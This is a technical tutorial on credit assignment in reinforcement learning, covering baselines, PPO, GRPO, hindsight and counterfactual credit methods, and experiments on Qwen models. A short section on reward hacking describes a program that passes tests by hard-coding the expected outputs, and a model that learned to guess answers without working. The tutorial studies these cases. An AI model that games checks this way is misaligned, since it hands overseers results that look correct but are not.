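Researchers usually justify baselines by the reduction in variance, but baselines can also affect which action an agent settles on. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. They deliberately set the baseline too low, at −1, so even a reward of 0 counted as +1 and reinforced the worse action whenever the agent chose it. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the chosen action was unlikely. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the agent settled permanently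 on the worse action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest.

A low baseline makes the agent favour actions it has already tried, while a high one makes it more likely to try others. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one below it by the same amount. Both gave updates with the same variance, but some runs with the lower baseline settled on an inferior action, while every plotted run with the higher one found the best action. An agent can get stuck even when its average update is correct, because each update also affects which actions it samples next.

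Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, show that subtracting $V$ helps the same variant by making its updates less aggressive, which stops the probability of the best action from vanishing. With a suitable learning rate, the policy then converges to the best one. Lower variance can't explain the benefit, because the variance can grow without limit whether or not the agent subtracts $V$. Ordinary REINFORCE is less prone to letting the best action's probability vanish, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for it in the two-action problem.

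### Actor-critic methods and PPO

An *actor-critic* method learns the baseline along with the policy. The policy is the actor, and the critic is a learned value function. Instead of waiting for the full return, the agent can use the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ as its estimate of the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t) $$

An actor-critic agent can make an action less likely before any negative reward arrives. If the action earns 0 and leads from a state with an estimated value of 0.8 to one with an estimated value of 0.3, the error without discounting is −0.5. These estimates come from the critic and can be wrong. If the second state is actually worth 0.9, the agent has penalised a good move.

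Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the previous section mentioned, usually works with a critic and also limits how far the policy moves on one batch of data. It compares the new probability of each action with the probability at the time the agent took it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A_t \mid S_t)}$$

It then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\text{Adv}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\text{Adv}_t\big)$$

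where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 50% gets no further encouragement from that batch once it reaches 60%, and no further discouragement once it falls to 40%. PPO makes several small updates from the same batch, and the limit stops them from adding up to a large change. It doesn't change the direction of the updates. A lucky return for action B still makes B more likely, but less so than in the table above.

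### Group-relative rewards in GRPO

In a language model, the policy gives probabilities for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. PPO's critic can provide a separate baseline for every token, but Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that researchers still debate how good those baselines are. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and the group's own results provide the baseline:

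$$\text{Adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 while each wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct answer gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in an answer receives that answer's number, which causes a problem discussed in a later section.

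| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO gives a correct answer a larger reward when most other answers in its group are wrong, and a wrong answer a larger penalty when most others are right. If all eight answers in a group are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common when questions are hard. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly will get all eight answers wrong about 92% of the time. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, leaves out questions on which every answer got the same score.

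Subtracting the mean reward can penalize a correct answer when another model grades the answers on a scale, but not when rewards are simply right or wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that with graded rewards, the sign of an answer's reward after subtraction depends on the rest of the batch. An answer that scores 0.6 becomes more likely in a batch that averages 0.4 and less likely in one that averages 0.8.

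### What a penalty can teach

A penalty makes the chosen action less likely. If there are only two actions, this is the same as encouraging the other, but if there are many, the penalty provides no evidence about which alternative is better. The softmax still redistributes the lost probability, giving more of it to alternatives that were already more likely.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60%, answer B 30% and answer C 10%, and only C is correct. The table shows the effect of one update with a learning rate of 1, which is large enough to make the changes visible.

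| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After a penalty of −1 for A | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| After a reward of +1 for C | 41% | 28% | 31% |

When A becomes less likely, most of its lost probability goes to B, which is also wrong. The agent would have to try B and receive a penalty for it before much of the probability reached C. A single reward for C raises C's probability far more, but the agent can only receive that reward after producing C, which it does in one attempt out of ten.

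Penalties work best when the policy already has a reasonable chance of giving the right answer. The choice of which mistakes to penalize may matter too. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that nearly right answers provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong ones.

### Training on only successes or only failures

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a language model can learn from penalties alone. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem in a batch. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. One version of the training used only the correct answers, and another used only the wrong ones. Neither version could subtract the average reward, because when all the rewards are the same, subtracting their average leaves zero and the model learns nothing.

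They measured the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k. A high pass@1 means the model is usually right, while a high pass@256 means its answers are varied enough to include a right one eventually. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a standard set of problems, and on the AIME 2025 competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
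|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO and GRPO did, without reducing the variety of the answers. Training on correct answers alone also raised single-attempt accuracy, but the model then solved fewer problems than the original model when each had 256 attempts. The AIME differences are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

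The baseline argument helps explain this. Training only on correct answers amounts to giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while training only on wrong answers amounts to giving 0 and −1. These rewards differ by a constant, so in the simplest version of the method the average updates are identical, but different samples trigger a change. Rewarding only successes works like a low baseline and reinforces the correct answers the model has already found at the expense of everything else, including other correct answers. Penalizing only failures works like a high baseline and keeps pushing the model towards alternatives. Chung and colleagues found the same contrast in much simpler problems.

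Zhu and colleagues also examined the updates token by token. A penalty hardly changes a token that the model was almost certain to produce, so penalizing a wrong answer does little damage to basic grammar. Penalties also stop once the model stops making the mistake. Even so, performance declined after hundreds of updates in the models trained only on wrong answers. Adding the correct answers at one-tenth weight prevented the decline.

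Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and got less favourable results for penalties alone. Each model trained for 300 steps on correct answers only, on wrong answers only, or on both with DAPO:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind of answer, but improved more with both. Wrong answers alone only matched DAPO when the model had 32 attempts.
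- A Qwen model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base failed in a different way each time. With only correct answers, it learned to guess the result without working through the problem. With only wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Penalties that continue for too long can lead a model to produce garbled text. Each penalty moves probability from the tokens the model used to other tokens. At first these are sensible alternatives, but if the model keeps failing, it is penalized for those too, and improbable tokens become more likely.

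Tang and colleagues also varied the relative weight of correct and wrong answers on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on held-out problems. This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties deserve more weight than rewards, but not the claim that penalties alone are enough. All of these models are Qwen models or build on them, and most of the training problems are mathematical, so the best balance may be different for other models or tasks.

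### Rewarding behaviour that happened to work

A policy gradient update strengthens the actions that preceded a good result, whether or not the designer wanted them. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of a beginner who plays football badly but wins because a teammate is very good. REINFORCE makes everything she did more likely, including her mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't prevent this, because she couldn't have known beforehand how good her teammate was.

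Luck of this kind cancels out over enough games if the policy doesn't change too much in the meantime, but a flaw in the reward doesn't. Suppose two of eight programs pass the available tests, one because it solves the problem and the other because it contains a list of the expected outputs. GRPO gives both +1.73. The second program's trick works every time, so more training makes it more common. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The guessing that Tang and colleagues observed is another case, since the reward depended only on the final answer.

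Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often such mistaken rewards could occur. They had Qwen3-4B write programs for three sets of coding problems and checked them with the public tests, which cover only some of the ways a program can fail. The tests rejected about 90% of the wrong programs, but of the programs that passed, 21% were wrong on one set, 24% on another and 64.5% on the third. Failing a test reliably meant that a program was wrong. Xu and colleagues add that such partial checks tend to accept a growing share of wrong answers during training, as the model learns to satisfy them.

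The method therefore uses passing answers only as evidence that the model can answer the question. It lowers the probability of failed answers and never directly raises the probability of passing ones. If two answers out of eight pass, the other six each get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the model doesn't change, because there is no evidence that the lost probability would move to passing answers. Each penalty also fades once the answer is much less likely than it was under the original model.

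Averaged over five sets of coding, logic and mathematics problems, the negative-only method raised the share that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. The advantage depends on having many attempts. On the CodeContests programming problems, GRPO solved 37.2% with a single attempt and the negative-only method solved 26.9%, barely more than the original model's 25.0%. With 512 attempts, the negative-only method solved 67.0%, while GRPO solved 48.5%, less than the original model's 51.1%. Before training, about four-fifths of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests were correct, so rewarding such programs improved the model's first answer on average, even though some rewards went to wrong programs.

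## Weighing an action by how much likelier it made the outcome

REINFORCE credits an action with all the reward that follows it, including reward that would have arrived anyway. Hindsight Credit Assignment (HCA), which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead weights each later reward by how much more likely the action made the state in which the reward arrived.

### The hindsight ratio

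The method relies on the *hindsight distribution* $h(a \mid s, y)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached state $y$. Without knowing how the run continued, the probability of $a$ is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. Bayes' rule shows how the later state changes it:

$$h(a \mid s, y) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

Here $P(y \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $y$ after taking $a$ in $s$, and $P(y \mid s)$ is the probability of reaching it when the agent follows its policy from $s$. Dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the *hindsight ratio*:

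$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the action made $y$ more likely, a ratio below 1 means it made $y$ less likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

Suppose an agent leaves a room by the north door in 25% of its runs and by the south door in 75%. It finds a treasure in 60% of the north runs and 20% of the south runs, so it finds the treasure in 30% of all runs. The agent went north in half of the successful runs, so $h(\text{north} \mid \text{treasure}) = 0.5$ and the ratio is $0.5/0.25 = 2$. Going north doubles the chance of the treasure, from 30% to 60%. The ratio for south is $0.5/0.75 = 2/3$.

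To learn $h$, Harutyunyan and colleagues train a classifier that takes two states from the same run and predicts which action the agent took in the earlier one. Every pair of states in a run provides a training example. They argue that learning to predict actions is often easier than learning to predict future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

### Credit for actions the agent did not take

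Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that weighting rewards by the ratio gives the usual action value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h(a \mid s, S_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,R_{t+k}\right]$$

The first term is the expected immediate reward, which the agent learns to predict separately. The average is over all runs from $s$, whichever action the agent took there, so a single run can update the estimate for every action. If the treasure is worth 1, a south run that finds it adds 2 to the total for north and 2/3 to the total for south. Since 30% of runs find the treasure, the averages are $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ and $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$, which are the correct values.

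A reward with a ratio of 1 adds the same amount to every action, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare. Elapsed time affects the weight only through the discount factor.

The extra updates do not add information. Suppose that in 100 runs, the agent found the treasure in 15 of its 25 north runs and 15 of its 75 south runs. If it estimates $h$ and $\pi$ by counting these runs, the formula gives north $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, which is the Monte Carlo average of the north runs, 15 out of 25. The method can do better only if the classifier also uses something else, such as earlier batches of runs, similar states, or a built-in bias toward treating an action as having had no effect.

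### Conditioning on the return

A second version of HCA replaces the later state with the return. The classifier now estimates $h(a \mid s, z)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$, given that the return from $s$ was $z$. The advantage is then an average over the runs in which the agent did take $a$:

$$\text{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G_t)}\right)G_t\right]$$

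Here the ratio is inverted, and only the action the agent took in each run gets credit. In the treasure example, north gets a credit of $1 - 0.25/0.5 = +0.5$ after a successful north run. South gets $1 - 0.75/0.5 = -0.5$ after a successful south run, so the agent becomes less likely to go south even though it found the treasure that way. On average, north gets $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and south gets $0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.1$. These are the true advantages, $0.6 - 0.3$ and $0.2 - 0.3$, because the value of the room is 0.3.

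This version needs no critic. It subtracts $G_t\,\pi/h$ from the return as a baseline. A baseline that depends on the action would normally bias the update, but this one doesn't, because its average is $V$ for every action. This holds as long as each action can lead to every return possible from the state, a condition the coin example breaks.

### Tests on three small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary actor-critic method on three tasks, each designed around some of the difficulties described in the first section. They averaged the results over 100 repeats.

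In Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain and can jump straight to the end from any state. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the end gives a reward of 1, so the agent should jump immediately. State-based HCA learned to do this faster than the actor-critic method. The difference in accuracy was greatest when the policy rarely jumped, because the ordinary method then had few runs from which to estimate the value of jumping.

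In Delayed Effect, the first action determines whether the run ends well or badly, but the states in between all look the same. The actor-critic method failed when it bootstrapped from those states. It succeeded with full returns, but got worse as the experimenters added noise to the rewards along the way. State-based HCA performed best with the noise. The return-based version did about as well as the actor-critic method, because the noise was part of the return it conditioned on.

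In the third task, Ambiguous Bandit, the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the two states give noisy rewards that average 1 and 2. Both versions learned faster than the actor-critic method. When the agent couldn't tell the two states apart, only the return-based version still learned faster.

State-based HCA solved Delayed Effect even when it bootstrapped from the identical-looking states, where an accurate hindsight distribution would equal the policy and provide no information. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier learning faster than the policy. If the policy has drifted towards the bad action, the middle states have a negative value, and the classifier overestimates how often the agent took that action. Multiplying the negative value by this overestimate pushes the policy back, so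 the error in $h$ helped the method succeed.

### When a later state reveals the action

State-based credit works poorly when later states contain traces of earlier actions. In key-to-door, the state includes whether the agent has the key. Suppose the agent takes the key in half of its runs. In every later state of those runs, the hindsight probability of having taken the key is 1 and the ratio is 2, even in states where the agent is picking apples. Taking the key therefore gets credit for the apples, as does leaving the key in the other runs. These errors cancel over many runs, but until then they hide the key's small effect on the final reward.

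Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, prove that in the extreme case the method gains nothing. If each sequence of actions leads to its own distinct state, state-based HCA gives the same update as REINFORCE. (The proof is for a simplified version, HCA+, which uses the observed immediate reward instead of a prediction. It performed as well as the original in their test.)

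This is common, because an agent needs detailed states to choose well. Images and continuous positions rarely repeat exactly, and an agent with a memory may store its past actions directly. Meulemans and colleagues compare playing the violin with playing a keyboard. Shifting a finger slightly changes a violin's pitch, but makes no difference on a keyboard as long as the finger hits the right key. State-based credit treats the exact finger position as equally important on both, because it measures how much an action contributed to reaching one precise state.

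### COCOA

Meulemans and colleagues' solution is to ask how much the action contributed to the reward, instead of to the state in which the reward arrived. They call the method Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA. Its *contribution coefficient* is the hindsight ratio minus 1, with a "rewarding outcome" $u$ in place of the later state:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

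The coefficient is 0 if the action made no difference to the outcome, positive if it made the outcome likelier and negative if it made it less likely. The policy update is

$$\sum_t\left[\nabla\log\pi(A_t \mid S_t)\,R_t + \sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid S_t)\sum_{k\ge1} w(S_t,a,U_{t+k})\,R_{t+k}\right]$$

The first term credits the action with its immediate reward, as REINFORCE does. The second term divides each later reward among all the actions the agent could have taken.

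Using the later state as $u$ gives HCA+ again. COCOA-reward uses the size of the reward as $u$. COCOA-feature uses a description of the object that produced the reward, learned by a network trained to predict rewards.

The update is correct on average if the coefficients are exact and $u$ is *fully predictive* of the reward. This means that once $u$ is known, also knowing the earlier state and action and the time at which $u$ occurred does not help predict the size of the reward. The size of the reward trivially meets this condition, and so does the full state if the reward depends only on the state.

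Among the outcomes that qualify, less detailed ones give less variance:

$$\text{reward} \le \text{object} \le \text{state} \le \text{REINFORCE}$$

Meulemans and colleagues prove this for a policy that learns only its first action and receives a reward only at the last step. Averaging REINFORCE's update over all the runs that end in the same state gives the state-based update. Averaging the state-based update over all the states with the same reward gives the reward-based update. Each round of averaging removes variance without changing the mean. In a test on branching environments with rewards at every step, REINFORCE's update again had the most variance and the reward-based update had the least.

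### Results on key-to-door

Their main experiment puts the key-to-door task on a straight track, with the key at the first step and a long row of apples before the door. In the longest version, with about 100 steps between key and door, the treasure behind the door is worth 0.04, and each apple is worth either 0.02 or 0.18 at random. If the agent collects every apple, the randomness in their values alone gives the return a standard deviation of about 0.8, or 20 times the value of the treasure.

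The task is small enough to calculate the exact coefficients and values, so Meulemans and colleagues could separate flaws in a method from errors in what it had learned. With exact coefficients, COCOA-reward learned to collect the treasure almost immediately, and so did a method with a perfect $Q$. Both versions of HCA did barely better than REINFORCE, and none of the three learned to take the key reliably in the time allowed.

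When neural networks had to learn the coefficients and values, both versions of COCOA still learned faster than every alternative. Their performance also stayed fairly stable as the distance between key and door grew from 20 to 100 steps, while the other methods got worse. A value function has to predict the total reward from the apples and the treasure, which gets harder with every apple, whereas COCOA only has to learn that taking the key doesn't affect the apples.

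Part of this success may come from the classifier's design. A plain network performed poorly, so Meulemans and colleagues gave it the policy's preferences as an extra input and combined the inputs in a way that makes it easy for the network to reproduce the policy. An output that matches the policy means that the action had no effect on the reward, which is correct for nearly every reward in this task.

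COCOA-reward identifies a reward only by its size. When the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple, COCOA-reward could no longer tell the two apart and its performance dropped noticeably, while COCOA-feature still performed well. COCOA-feature also adapted faster when the treasure suddenly became harmful. It had already learned coefficients linking actions to the treasure and could reuse them with the new, negative reward.

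If every state has its own reward value, the reward reveals as much about the action as the state does, and COCOA loses its advantage too. This can happen when rewards vary continuously. Meulemans and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards, which lowers the variance but adds some bias.

Combining COCOA with bootstrapping also brings back the state-based coefficients and their noise, because a value estimate requires a full state. Meulemans and colleagues found that the proof for HCA's own bootstrapped version wrongly assumes that two quantities are independent. They could find no simple fix, but they prove a corrected formula of their own.

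### The coin example

Suppose that in the coin example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for A or 0 for B, and the coin's reward of 10 or −10 arrives one step later. The policy again picks each action half the time.

If the next state shows only the coin, the state-based method works well. Heads is as likely after A as after B, so the ratio is 1 and the coin has no effect on how the two actions compare. If the next state also shows which action the agent took, the ratio is 2 for that action and 0 for the other. The chosen action then gets full credit for the coin, as in REINFORCE.

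The return-based version has a different problem, because each of the four possible returns (11, −9, 10 and −10) can follow only one action. A return of 11, for example, never follows B, which breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate. The hindsight probability of the chosen action is always 1, so its credit is $(1 - 0.5/1)\,G$, or half the return. The average credit is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. This gap should be 1, so the expected update is half the true one. The noise is also halved, so the result is the same as running REINFORCE at half the learning rate.

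COCOA-reward handles the coin's payment separately. A payment of 10 is equally likely after either action, so its coefficient is 0, and only the action's own reward counts. The table shows the probability of A after one run, using the previous section's learning rate of 0.1.

| First run | REINFORCE, or HCA+ if the state shows the action | Return-based HCA | COCOA-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 75% | 63% | 52.5% |
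| A, tails | 29% | 39% | 52.5% |
| B, heads | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| B, tails | 73% | 62% | 50% |

COCOA's average update is the same as REINFORCE's, but it varies only about a twentieth as much from run to run. This assumes that the coefficients are exact and that each reward is recorded separately. If the record contained only the combined reward of 11, −9, 10 or −10, COCOA would also reduce to REINFORCE.

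The bias of the return-based version can slow learning, and it can also stop the agent from learning to always choose the best action. In the earlier example without a coin, A gives a reward of 101 and B gives 100. Each return again reveals the action, so A's credit is $101 \times (1-\pi(A))$ and B's is $100 \times (1-\pi(B))$. An action therefore loses credit as its probability rises. The two credits are equal when the probability of A is about 50.2%, and the average update pushes the policy towards that point instead of towards always choosing A. Meulemans and colleagues demonstrate the same bias with rewards of 1 and −2, where the true advantages are 1 and −2 but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3.

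### Estimating the ratio

Even when the formula is valid, dividing one estimated probability by another is risky. If an action has a probability of 50% under the policy and 2% in hindsight, the return-based ratio is 25. If the classifier estimates the hindsight probability at 1% instead, the ratio is 50.

Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, found that this made return-based HCA highly unstable when they combined it with PPO. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 helped, but the agent still learned slowly. Their alternative, H-DICE, borrows a technique for estimating a ratio without dividing. To find the ratio of two distributions $p$ and $q$, it trains a network $\phi$ to minimize

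$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_q[\phi^2] - \mathbb{E}_p[\phi]$$

At each point this is $\tfrac{1}{2}q\phi^2 - p\phi$, which is smallest when $\phi = p/q$. In H-DICE, $p$ is the distribution with actions drawn from the policy, and $q$ is the one with actions drawn from the hindsight classifier. A third network predicts how likely each return is, and multiplying its output by $\phi$ gives the ratio up to a constant factor.

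Velu and colleagues tested H-DICE on two grid worlds, a simulated moon landing and four simulated robots, withholding all rewards until the end of the run. H-DICE learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO and both simpler forms of HCA on the grid worlds, the landing task and two of the robots. It did about as well as PPO on the other two robots, but all these results are averages of only three repeats.

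It is less clear that the improvement comes from identifying the responsible actions. Velu and colleagues motivate the method with a run in which the agent walks through fire three times, then picks up a diamond and ends with a negative return. Ideally, the agent would become more likely to pick up the diamond. With a negative return, that requires a ratio above 1, so that $(1 - \text{ratio}) \times \text{return}$ is positive. In the main experiments, however, both networks that make up the H-DICE ratio have outputs between 0 and 1, so their product can't exceed 1. Every action in a run with a negative return is therefore discouraged or left alone. (Velu and colleagues report that changing the limit on $\phi$ made little difference to performance.)

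They also list the ratios at one position in a grid world after training, where moving left leads into fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The policy moved left with a probability of 0.002 and right with a probability of 0.845. The table adds the credit that follows from each ratio, $(1 - \text{ratio}) \times \text{return}$:

| Return | Action | Hindsight probability | Ratio by division | Credit by division | Ratio from H-DICE | Credit from H-DICE |
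|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Left (fire) | 0.349 | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |
| −100 | Right (diamond) | 0.210 | 4.019 | +302 | 0.139 | −86 |
| 69 | Left (fire) | 0.163 | 0.013 | +68 | 0.015 | +68 |
| 69 | Right (diamond) | 0.434 | 1.949 | −65 | 0.014 | +68 |

Velu and colleagues point out that the H-DICE ratios vary much less than the direct ones and still follow some of their trends. But at this position, at least, the H-DICE ratios hardly depend on the action, so H-DICE mostly rescales the return. After a return of −100, moving into the fire and moving towards the diamond both get a credit of about −86, and after a return of 69, both get about 68.

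Division separates the actions, but not reliably. It gives moving right a credit of +302 after the bad return, which has the correct sign, but −65 after the good one, which has the wrong sign. The error probably comes from the classifier. Averaged over the returns the policy obtains, the hindsight probabilities should equal the policy's, but both values for left are far above the policy's 0.002 and both values for right are far below its 0.845.

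H-DICE also needs varied returns. Velu and colleagues expect it to struggle when every run scores either 0 or 1, as with the outcome rewards that researchers often use to train language models. (A later section covers methods in which a language model estimates the hindsight ratio itself.)

### How counterfactual the credit is

The HCA and COCOA papers both use the word "counterfactual" for updates to actions the agent didn't take. In the stricter sense from the first section, a counterfactual keeps the chance events of the run fixed. The hindsight ratio averages over those events, so it is interventional rather than counterfactual in that sense.

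The difference shows up in the version of the coin example where heads pays 10 for A and nothing for B, and tails does the reverse. Suppose the agent picks A, the coin lands heads and the agent earns 10. The literal answer to the question in Meulemans and colleagues' title, whether the agent would have got that reward with another action, is no. But a payment of 10 is equally likely after A and B, so COCOA's coefficient is 0, as if the choice hadn't mattered. Return-based HCA also gives a credit of 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe that credit as the action's impact with later decisions and the environment's randomness unchanged, but that description is wrong here, because B would have earned nothing on the same flip.

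0 is the right answer for choosing future actions, because neither action is better on average. Meulemans and colleagues state that their coefficients measure the effect of an intervention. They show that an agent can learn this effect from ordinary runs if it sees the full state, because its policy then chooses actions using only the state, so no hidden factor can influence both the action and the reward. A strict counterfactual would also require inferring how the coin landed, which they leave to future work.

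## Separating an action's effect from luck and from other agents

Hindsight ratios and COCOA average over the chance events in a run. A method can also estimate which chance events occurred and subtract their effect before it credits the action. The same approach works when several agents share a reward, because each agent can treat the others' choices as chance events.

### A baseline that includes luck

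Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), the method of Mesnard and colleagues, changes only the baseline. In the example of the football beginner who wins because of a strong teammate, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The ordinary baseline for an even match is 0, so winning gives all her actions a credit of +1. But by the end of the game she knows how good her teammate is. A team with that player nearly always wins, so a baseline that accounts for the teammate's skill is close to 1, and her credit is close to 0.

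In general, the credit for an action is

$$G_t - V(S_t, \Phi_t)$$

where $\Phi_t$ is information from later in the run and $V(S_t,\Phi_t)$ is the average return from the state when that information holds. In the coin example, $\Phi$ is the result of the flip. The average return is 10.5 after heads and −9.5 after tails. The table uses the same learning rate of 0.1 as before.

| First run | Return | Average for that flip | Credit | P(A) afterwards |
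|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 11 | 10.5 | +0.5 | 51.2% |
| A, tails | −9 | −9.5 | +0.5 | 51.2% |
| B, heads | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 | 51.2% |
| B, tails | −10 | −9.5 | −0.5 | 51.2% |

The credit equals the true advantage in every run. After the lucky run with B, REINFORCE raises the probability of B from 50% to 73%, while CCA lowers it to about 48.8%.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that the extra information never makes the credit noisier on average:

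$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(S_t,\Phi_t))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(S_t))^2\big]$$

This holds because an average that uses more information predicts the return at least as well as one that uses less. The printed proof has one inequality reversed, but the result is correct. In the coin example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 100.25.

### Why the information must not depend on the action

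Suppose $\Phi$ is the return itself. The average return among runs that returned 10 is 10, so the credit is always zero and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent treats every result as luck.

The problem is that the return in this example reveals the action. For a given state and a given $\Phi$, the baseline's average contribution to the policy update is

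$$V(s,\Phi)\sum_a P(a \mid s,\Phi)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

If $\Phi$ carries no information about the action, $P(a \mid s,\Phi)$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the sum is zero for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline. Otherwise the baseline can bias the update. Multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s,\Phi)$ removes the bias, provided that $P(a \mid s,\Phi)$ is positive for every action the policy might have taken. The return-based version of Hindsight Credit Assignment is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the return. But the ratio adds noise, so CCA instead requires $\Phi$ to be independent of the action given the state.

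The condition applies only to the action that is receiving credit. $\Phi_t$ may depend on the agent's later actions.

Researchers can sometimes choose suitable information by hand. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft II agent whose baseline included the opponent's private observations. This requires access to information the agent lacks and confidence that the action didn't affect it. CCA instead learns $\Phi$ from the recorded run, using four parts that train together:

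- A summary network reads the run, including what happened after the action, and produces $\Phi_t$.
- A value network predicts the return from the state and $\Phi_t$.
- A classifier tries to work out the action from the state and $\Phi_t$.
- The policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

The summary network has two goals that pull against each other. It has to help the value network predict the return, but it pays a penalty if the classifier does better than the policy's own probabilities at guessing the action. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

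$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log h(a \mid s,\Phi)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier's estimate. The penalty is zero when $h$ matches the policy. A weak classifier can therefore make $\Phi$ look independent when it isn't, which biases the credit.

### Tests with noisy rewards

In their simplest test, Mesnard and colleagues gave the agent a whole number between −10 and 10, and the agent replied with a number from the same range. The reward was random noise minus the squared difference between the two numbers. The agent also received a list of numbers that combined the original number, its reply and the noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient method got much worse, while CCA hardly changed. With very little noise, CCA did worse than the ordinary method because its summary still contained some information about the action, which led it to attribute part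 of the action's effect to luck. Weakening the independence penalty made performance much worse.

Their version of key-to-door has ten apples between the key and the door. In each run, every apple is worth 1 or every apple is worth 10, and opening the door pays 1. An agent that collects all the apples but never takes the key earns 10 or 100, so its ordinary baseline is 55. The table shows the credit it would give for taking the key and opening the door, compared with doing neither:

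| | Ordinary baseline, rich apples | Ordinary baseline, poor apples | Baseline that includes apple value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | +46 | −44 | +1 |
| Neither | +45 | −45 | 0 |

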